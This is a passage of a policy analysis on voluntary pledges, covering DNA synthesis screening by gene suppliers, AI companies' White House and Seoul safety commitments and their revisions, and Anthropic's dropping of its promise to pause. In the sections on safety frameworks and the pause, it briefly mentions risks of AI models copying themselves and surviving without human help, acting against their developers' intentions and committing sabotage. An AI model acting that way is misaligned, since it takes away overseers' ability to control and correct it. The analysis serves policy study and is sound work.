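Five German companies started a second group in 2007 and drafted a code under which human experts would examine orders, an expensive process. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper system in which software would compare orders with a fixed list, without anyone looking at the results. Critics objected that it would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and the two companies withdrew it within months. In theory, an industry with little power over its members should settle on an easy code,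 but here the stricter version won, perhaps because so many firms were already following it.

GeneArt and DNA2.0 then joined Blue Heron, GenScript and IDT to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009. Under its protocol, members promise to check sequences and customers, keep screening records for eight years, refuse and report suspicious orders, and obey the law. They compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens. An expert reviews any match, then accepts the order, refuses it or investigates the customer further. Members also promise to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories.

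The consortium's five founders said they held 80% of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). The consortium had 23 members by 2022, yet Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* also puts its share at roughly 80%. Hovde and colleagues report an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. These figures are less reliable than their agreement suggests. The founders supplied their own market share figure, and the 20% estimate may simply be the consortium's share subtracted from the total, although membership does not determine how well a company screens.

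A company must show that it can screen orders before it joins the consortium, but the consortium does not require another test afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Outside tests have found weaknesses in screening at both members and non-members, though the consortium called one of those tests misleading.

This pledge has lasted better than most. The consortium has grown, and it expanded its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research centre, found that most suppliers were following the government's voluntary guidance. But nobody can rule out undetected non-compliance, because a member that passed the consortium's entrance test years ago could since have cut the staff who review orders.

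### What a company saves by not screening

Software does the first check cheaply, and several programs are free, but having people review the flagged orders costs more. Rose and colleagues, who include a Twist employee, report that screening flags about 5% of orders and that reviewing a flagged order can take several hours.

Suppose 5% of orders are flagged and each flagged order takes three hours to review at $80 an hour. Each review then costs $240, which averages $12 across all orders. That is 3% of the price of a $400 order but 12% of the price of a $100 one. The cost of making genes has fallen more than tenfold since the mid-2000s, while experts have not become cheaper, so screening takes a growing share of a careful company's revenue.

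A company that skips the reviews can charge less, deliver sooner and accept orders that others refuse. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at one of the companies that screen, expects that some supplier will eventually choose the revenue over screening. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound. Skipped screening is much harder to detect than a breach of an advertising code, because the customer receives the same molecule either way and rivals cannot tell from a quick delivery whether anyone reviewed the order.

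No one knows how many sales go to suppliers that don't screen orders. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology firms increasingly order cheap bulk DNA from China. As of January 2026, only one Chinese supplier had declared that it followed the US government's screening framework. But some of the largest Chinese suppliers, including BGI, belong to the consortium, and their prices could reflect lower manufacturing costs rather than weaker safety practices.

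Benchtop machines make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Screening has to happen in the machine or through an online service it connects to. Suppliers still make most synthetic DNA centrally, but the machines are becoming cheaper. As they spread, a pledge by companies that take orders will cover a smaller share of the DNA that people make. Machine makers will be tempted to leave out screening, as suppliers are, because some buyers would prefer a machine without it.

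### From guidance to a condition of funding

An advisory board told the US government in 2006 to require common screening standards and to make federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that met them. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because it could update guidance more easily than a law. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the first version in 2010. Some in the industry complained that its standards were weaker than the ones they already followed. A 2023 revision extended the guidance to more kinds of genetic material, to resellers and to makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers, but it was still voluntary.

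The White House science office set the funding condition in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024). Starting in April 2025, researchers with federal grants would have to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The government needed no new power over suppliers because it could enforce the framework through their customers. Texas used the same kind of leverage to push banks out of a climate pledge.

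The government has considerable leverage because it funds so much of the research. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cite an estimate that federal money pays for 75% of American life-science research. In the five-firm example from the theory of repeated games, a firm that broke its pledge gained 2 a year in sales, and to deter this, the others needed a 22% chance of catching it. If three-quarters of those sales came from customers who could not buy unscreened DNA, the gain would fall to 0.5 and the required chance to 14%. The firm would also risk losing the government-funded customers it already had. This assumes that buyers know which suppliers screen, but under the 2024 framework suppliers vouched for their own screening.

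The framework had little time to work before President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. In May he signed another order that gave agencies until August to revise or replace the framework, and they missed that deadline by 15 months. Epstein and colleagues, writing before the replacement appeared, found that researchers were unsure which rules applied to them. A funding condition can therefore erode too, if the government stops maintaining it.

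The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a much tougher system. Grant recipients may buy only from certified suppliers, which must screen orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers for weaknesses. Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

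The policy does not bind privately funded buyers or the suppliers that serve only them. These suppliers have little reason to pay for screening, and NTI points out that a later administration could change the policy. The table compares it with other measures as of late 2026, drawing on NTI, Epstein and colleagues, and Mehta and Hopkins.

| Measure | Who must comply | What backs it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
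| US federal policy, November 2026 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Loss of funding, and the law against defrauding the government | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the US | Binding rules from the Commerce Department | Introduced in January 2026, not passed |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Nobody | Nothing, as it is voluntary | Published |
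| EU Biotech Act | All companies making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Audits, and fines of up to 5% of yearly global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Rules that a regulator would write | Stalled in a dispute over genetic modification |

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced their own bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August 2026, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. At the state level, California passed a law in 2022 on purchases by its state universities, and a legislator there proposed rules for suppliers in February 2026.

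### Why leading firms want a law

Twist, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the Senate bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. In June 2026 the leaders of American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives gave up little by signing, since the law would bind a different industry.

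DNA makers say they want a law because they already pay for screening and want competitors to pay as well. A law would also protect them from the damage a careless rival could do to the industry's reputation, and it would settle how much screening is enough. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said this uncertainty is now the largest burden of screening. Suppliers do not know whether they are spending more than their competitors, and scientists cannot predict which orders will need extra paperwork.

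A less flattering explanation is that big firms want to raise their rivals' costs. Suppose a law required every supplier to spend $200,000 a year on staff and audits. A company with 100,000 orders a year would pay $2 per order, while one with 1,000 orders would pay $200. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench large firms in this way, and Rose and colleagues also expect small firms to find compliance harder.

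Hovde and colleagues, two of whom work for a group that campaigns for compulsory screening, think this is unlikely. Small suppliers mostly sell specialised DNA at prices high enough that screening is a minor expense, and they can use free software or pay another company to screen orders. If either option cut the fixed cost in the example to $20,000, the small firm would pay $20 per order. Hovde and colleagues also suggest lighter paperwork for start-ups that already work closely with their customers.

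They argue both that screening is too cheap to keep newcomers out and that companies that screen need protection from those that don't. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true if the cost difference is small and customers for bulk DNA are very sensitive to price. A screening law would then help the big suppliers most in the bulk market, where the scale of their factories is already their main advantage over newcomers.

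The endorsements alone don't show which explanation is right. A firm that already screens would support the law under either one, since it would pay little extra while its non-screening rivals would bear the full cost of screening. Some supporters have a more direct interest. Aclid, which also endorsed the Senate bill, sells screening services. Industry support has also depended on which government was making the rules. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain a certificate or pay up to $1,000 a day. The state's technology trade association opposed it, arguing that the issue should be left to federal law, and the bill died before a floor vote.

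Support for repeated testing would be a better sign of the big firms' intentions than support for a law, because testing would expose their own failures as well as their rivals'. It would also give outsiders regular evidence that members still keep their promises, which the consortium has never offered. If large suppliers backed a law but resisted the tests, the suspicion that they mainly wanted to burden small competitors would be much stronger.

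For people at risk from an epidemic, the suppliers' motives matter less than whether the law leaves dangerous buyers a supplier that does not screen. A British analysis cited by Hovde and colleagues estimated that compulsory screening would yield £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, although any such figure depends on guesses about how likely an attack is. Rose and colleagues warn that a national law could send customers to cheaper foreign suppliers that do not screen. The American bill would reduce that problem by covering foreign companies that sell in the United States, whose buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think such a rule could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide, because suppliers that wanted American customers would have to screen.

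## AI companies' promises to governments, 2023 and 2024

The AI executives who asked Congress to make DNA screening compulsory run companies that have made their own safety promises. Someone could use a capable AI model to help make a pathogen or break into a power company's computers, and most of the victims would never have used the model. In 2023 and 2024, AI companies made two sets of promises to governments about such dangers, and nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking whether they kept either set.

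### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The official announcement, held in the policy archive AGORA (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), named no one to check that the companies complied. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. As Rost notes, officials and executives negotiated the commitments without public deliberation, so the people at risk had no part in writing them.

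The table follows the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Model weights are the numbers a company gets by training a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The last column gives the signatories' average scores from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which rated companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises.

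| Commitment | Most definite part | What it left open | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | Outside experts take part, for all major public releases | How much testing is enough | 35% |
| Share information on risks | Set up or join a forum for it | What to share | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Only staff who need the weights can reach them | How strong the defences must be | 17% |
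| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes | How large the rewards must be | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-made content | Watermarks or records of origin for sound and images | Text made by AI | 92% |
| Report on models' abilities and limits | A report for every significant new public release | When to publish it | 64% |
| Research risks to society | None | What counts as "protecting children", for example | 55% |
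| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | None | Almost everything | 35% |

In the July text, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the commitments that specified which models they covered applied only to models more powerful than any already released. A company behind the leader could therefore release its best model so far without those commitments applying, as long as the model was no better than the leader's. The September text closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. But it also loosened the clause on testing, in which companies had promised to give significant attention to a list of dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The new text added "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which let each company decide what was relevant.

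The commitments also left out the decision that matters most to outsiders, whether to release a model. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments did not explain how test results should affect that decision, or how a company should decide whether to let anyone download a model. A company could therefore test a model, find that it helped people make weapons, publish a report and release the model anyway without breaking a promise.

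Researchers had worried that competition law might limit cooperation on safety between AI companies. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's support might ease that concern, a benefit that does not depend on the wording of the pledges. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024.

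### What companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company's bounty scheme covers its AI systems. They looked for answers in material that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers each scored every company on every question, making 480 decisions apiece. They agreed on 363 of these, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

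The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, IBM 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, which is based on full marks for Palantir, even though the text lists it among the companies that scored zero.) The 92% average for marking AI-made content is too generous because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and got credit for a promise that did not apply to them. The other eight averaged 84%.

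Some of the other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

The study measures what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its model weights well but keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves. A company could also earn a point while doing things that worked against the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents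 the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show what the commitments caused, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and no companies that never signed. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, which it might have done anyway because it is good advertising. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices suited the commitments better. A stronger test would score companies such as DeepSeek, which signed neither set of promises, over the same years.

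These results describe the companies as they were two years ago. Researchers have since paid more attention to the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The 16 included all seven of the first White House signatories, as well as xAI and companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

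*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) addressed whether to develop or deploy a model at all, a decision that the White House commitments had left out. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not. Each also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

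But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could withhold details whose release would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It would share more with governments "as appropriate". The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

Twelve of the 20 companies have published a framework. The dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). The scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at the research group SaferAI compared the frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

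| Company | First framework | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 20% |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 10% |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 11% |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 21% |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 24% |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 18% |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 18% |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 16% |
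| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 8% |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | 16% |

Three of the companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise did not prompt those. But six published theirs between 3 and 11 February 2025, which suggests the deadline mattered. Anyone could check whether a company had met the deadline, as with the carmakers' promise to fit automatic brakes.

Even so, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI published nothing. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM only summarised its existing practices, while Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, which matches these six plus IBM and Samsung. The six include all three Chinese signatories.

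The frameworks differ in the dangers they cover. Google DeepMind's includes weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that act against their developers' intentions. Cohere's focuses on more familiar problems such as malware and illegal discrimination. Cohere rejected the risk of models acting autonomously because it considered the research immature. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, although thresholds were central to what companies promised in Seoul. Eight frameworks set conditions for halting development, but Anthropic has since loosened its unilateral commitments.

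The companies' promises also differ in who checks compliance. G42 promises an outside audit every year. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Early verification of Responsible Care was similarly limited. Seven of the 12 companies mentioned no internal audit.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the 12 companies' best provision on each point would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The scores also depend partly on judgement, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks. The AI Safety Index, which also uses other evidence, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead.

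Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure a model's risk compared with the risk of rivals' models. If one company releases a model that helps people attack computer networks, the next company can release an equally dangerous one and conclude that its model adds little risk. The danger to outsiders could then keep rising while every company stayed within its own threshold.

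### Missing reports and quiet changes

In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft framework included a commitment to share its test results, though it is debatable whether xAI had to follow the draft yet. The draft also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. When xAI published its final framework in August, it left those thresholds out.

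At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four AI developers agreed to let officials test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given this problem, and when it would push for mandatory ones, the government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

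Sometimes a company and its critics disagree about what the company promised. Meta claimed to have met its White House commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they gave credit only for sharing information beyond what a company had made public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty scheme but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Nobody has the authority to interpret the commitments, so both companies can keep using their own readings.

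Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions from seven companies up to July 2026 and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these additions are counted as changes, the 230 make up just under half of the total.

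Companies weakened some of their promises in ways that are easy to miss. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace. The company later replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

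Companies promised in Seoul to publicly explain changes to their approach and the reasons for them. Zhu found no explanation from xAI for any of its four revisions. The other companies' explanations omitted 30% of the changes, and for another 34% they gave only the general topic or left out what had changed. The companies were more open about strengthened commitments, failing to clearly identify 52% of them, compared with 70% of weakened ones.

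Zhu classified the changes with help from Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, and no other person coded them independently. Classifications by other Claude models broadly agreed on which commitments had become weaker, but agreed less on how clearly companies had explained the changes. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the figures for openness.

### Promises that became law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. In the reasoning quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

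The EU took a less direct approach. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks, but a company can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary code of practice. The table compares the two sets of rules with what companies had promised in Seoul, drawing on Zhu, METR, and Stelling and colleagues.

| Promise in Seoul | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
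|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and comply with it | Signatories must supply one to the EU's AI Office |
| Set thresholds for severe risks | The framework must describe them | Risk levels must be measurable, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Explain changes | Companies must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days of a significant change | Signatories must record how and why the text changed, and send updates to the AI Office within five business days |

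The White House promises on testing and reporting applied to public releases, so they did not cover models that companies use only internally, for instance to automate their own research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues argue that officials need to know more about such models. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal use as well, and New York's RAISE Act, according to the same paper, requires developers to file periodic private reports.

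California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine may be too small to matter. If a company could earn an extra $20 million by releasing a model before finishing a test its framework required, a single fine would take at most a twentieth of the gain, even if the state were certain to catch the violation.

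SB 53 may also encourage companies to promise less, since they can avoid a fine by deleting a commitment they would otherwise break. There is little sign of this so far. In the revisions Zhu could compare, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them before the law took effect, compared with 72% afterward. But these figures come from only eight revisions, and companies may have begun preparing for the law before it took effect.

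Zhu thinks the rules on explaining changes are too loose, because a company can satisfy them without listing each commitment it altered. Anthropic has gone further than the law requires by publishing marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026, and its announcement did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 significant changes.

Companies still make many of the most important choices. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them decide how dangerous a model must be to cross one. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn that companies' wide discretion and their role in writing technical standards could weaken the EU AI Act's limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They also doubt that governments have enough technical experts to enforce the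 rules well.

The vaguest White House promises, such as using AI to help fight cancer, remain voluntary. President Biden's executive order on AI safety has since been revoked, but the companies' commitments were separate from it and nobody formally withdrew them. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They did not specify whose regulations, so a company could argue that SB 53 or the AI Act has already released it from the promises those laws overlap.

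## AI companies' promises to pause

Keeping a promise to pause costs an AI company more than keeping any other promise in its safety framework, because the company has to stop training or releasing better models while its rivals carry on. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. It has kept the old versions of its policy online, so anyone can trace how the wording changed.

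### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

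Each level required stronger safeguards than the last. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to comply. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in the effective compute used in training, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test would have four times as much effective compute at the next, still short of that level.

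Anthropic promised to stop training if a test gave a warning before the next level's security was ready. The pause would last until that security was ready, unless closer study showed that the warning was a false alarm. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic could loosen these rules in response to other developers' behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. A footnote added that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's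 most notable feature.

Anthropic's promise to pause was always revocable, because its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that receives reports on the company's safety decisions.

### How the escape clause grew

Anthropic admitted to some small breaches in the first year and still lists them on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Version 2.0, in October 2024, allowed six months between tests instead of three and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody yet knew how to measure such a margin reliably. Both points are plausible, but the changes relaxed rules that the company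 had just broken.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to pause training if it could not secure a dangerous model. The larger change was in a footnote, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The policy's list of notable changes did not mention the new clause.

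An ordinary competitor could now release Anthropic from its promise; under version 1.0, it would have taken something like a rogue state. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the risk the competitor had already created. Suppose one company releases a model without safeguards and creates a 2% yearly chance of a disaster, and each further unsafe model adds half a percentage point. Every later company can truthfully call its contribution small, but after four more such models the yearly chance has doubled to 4%.

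Anthropic then made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it switched on its level 3 safeguards, it decided that security at that level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Version 3.0 replaced most of the policy on 24 February 2026. The table below shows the main promise in successive texts, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as it stood in July.

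| Version | When Anthropic would pause | How rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fell behind its models | It could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever it could not secure a dangerous model | It could lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards and it did not | It promised the strongest safeguards only in those two situations |
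| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in 3.0 |

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that society cares about the total risk from all developers. Its main concern was that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

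The argument works only if a careful company does more good by staying in the race than its own models do harm. That may be true of Anthropic, but a company that just didn't want to lose sales would make the same argument, so outsiders learn little about a company's motives from hearing it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a second reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay that presents his own views, not the company's. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

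A hypothetical example shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a pause costs a company $2 billion, and releasing a model that has crossed the threshold does $20 billion of harm on average, of which the company bears $1 billion. Society gains from a pause if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%, but the company loses a net $1 billion by pausing even if it is certain the model has crossed it. If nobody outside can check the tests, a rule that requires a pause when the company finds that its model has crossed the threshold gives the company a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Dropping the pause requirement removes that incentive, but also the protection that an honest finding would have given outsiders.

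Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 fits this account. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, similar to what the threshold would have required, so it did not use its decision to avoid scrutiny altogether.

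Anthropic's third reason is that the evidence of danger was less clear than it had expected. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other developers enough that they would act together. In May 2025 it switched on its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were too weak to help amateurs make biological weapons. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it still could not show the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. More powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on evidence like this would seem to be raising a false alarm.

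A single company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that promises to pause until such protection exists could have to pause for years.

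The old policy did achieve something where its demands were manageable. Karnofsky believes that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Filters for such requests affect many teams, slow the product and sometimes block harmless customers. The public commitment gave busy staff a reason to cooperate and one official the authority to coordinate them. This is an insider's judgement, with no other company for comparison, but it suggests that a pledge can change a company's conduct when keeping it is much less burdensome than a pause.

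### The case against the change

Critics reply that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Some say employees repeatedly told them so in private. This is difficult to check, but the company also published a description of the policy as one it was adopting unilaterally, which supports their account. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also points out that the company could always revise the policy. METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, had suggested from the start that they include an escape clause.

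Williams and Freund give a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI. They at first viewed Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause negatively, mainly because it makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The promise discouraged such releases, since breaking it would have exposed Anthropic to public scrutiny and perhaps new regulation. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to everyone else. It will not have the same effect if Anthropic admits high risk in a published report and then justifies a release.

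They came to see the change more favourably after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause instead of pausing, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They prefer the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

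But they also expect people to have less confidence in Anthropic's next commitments. This is a practical problem for a policy that relies on rivals' trust because, as in the repeated game described earlier, a company that doubts its rivals' promises has less reason to keep its own.

Other companies may also copy Anthropic's retreat without copying what it offered in exchange. Karnofsky is less worried, because he does not believe any leading AI company would pause significantly on its own under such a policy, however it was worded. If he is right, the promise would have failed outsiders anyway, but they have still lost the main penalty available to them, which was the embarrassment a company would have faced for breaking it.

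Anthropic could instead have kept the old text and waited to see whether it ever needed the escape clause. Karnofsky argues that keeping two incompatible plans would have confused staff, and that a last-minute reversal would have taught other companies to scrap promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He also doubts that using the clause would have alarmed anyone.

The two explanations of the change partly conflict. Anthropic's policy attributes it to a collective-action problem, which implies that every company would prefer a general slowdown. Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he denies that the race is mainly a coordination problem. If he is right, better promises between companies would not help much, and only a law could hold back the unwilling ones. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic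 should be campaigning harder for such a law.

### What Anthropic offered instead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Protection against theft by hostile states is now a recommendation to the industry, though most people had understood the old policy to require it at higher levels.

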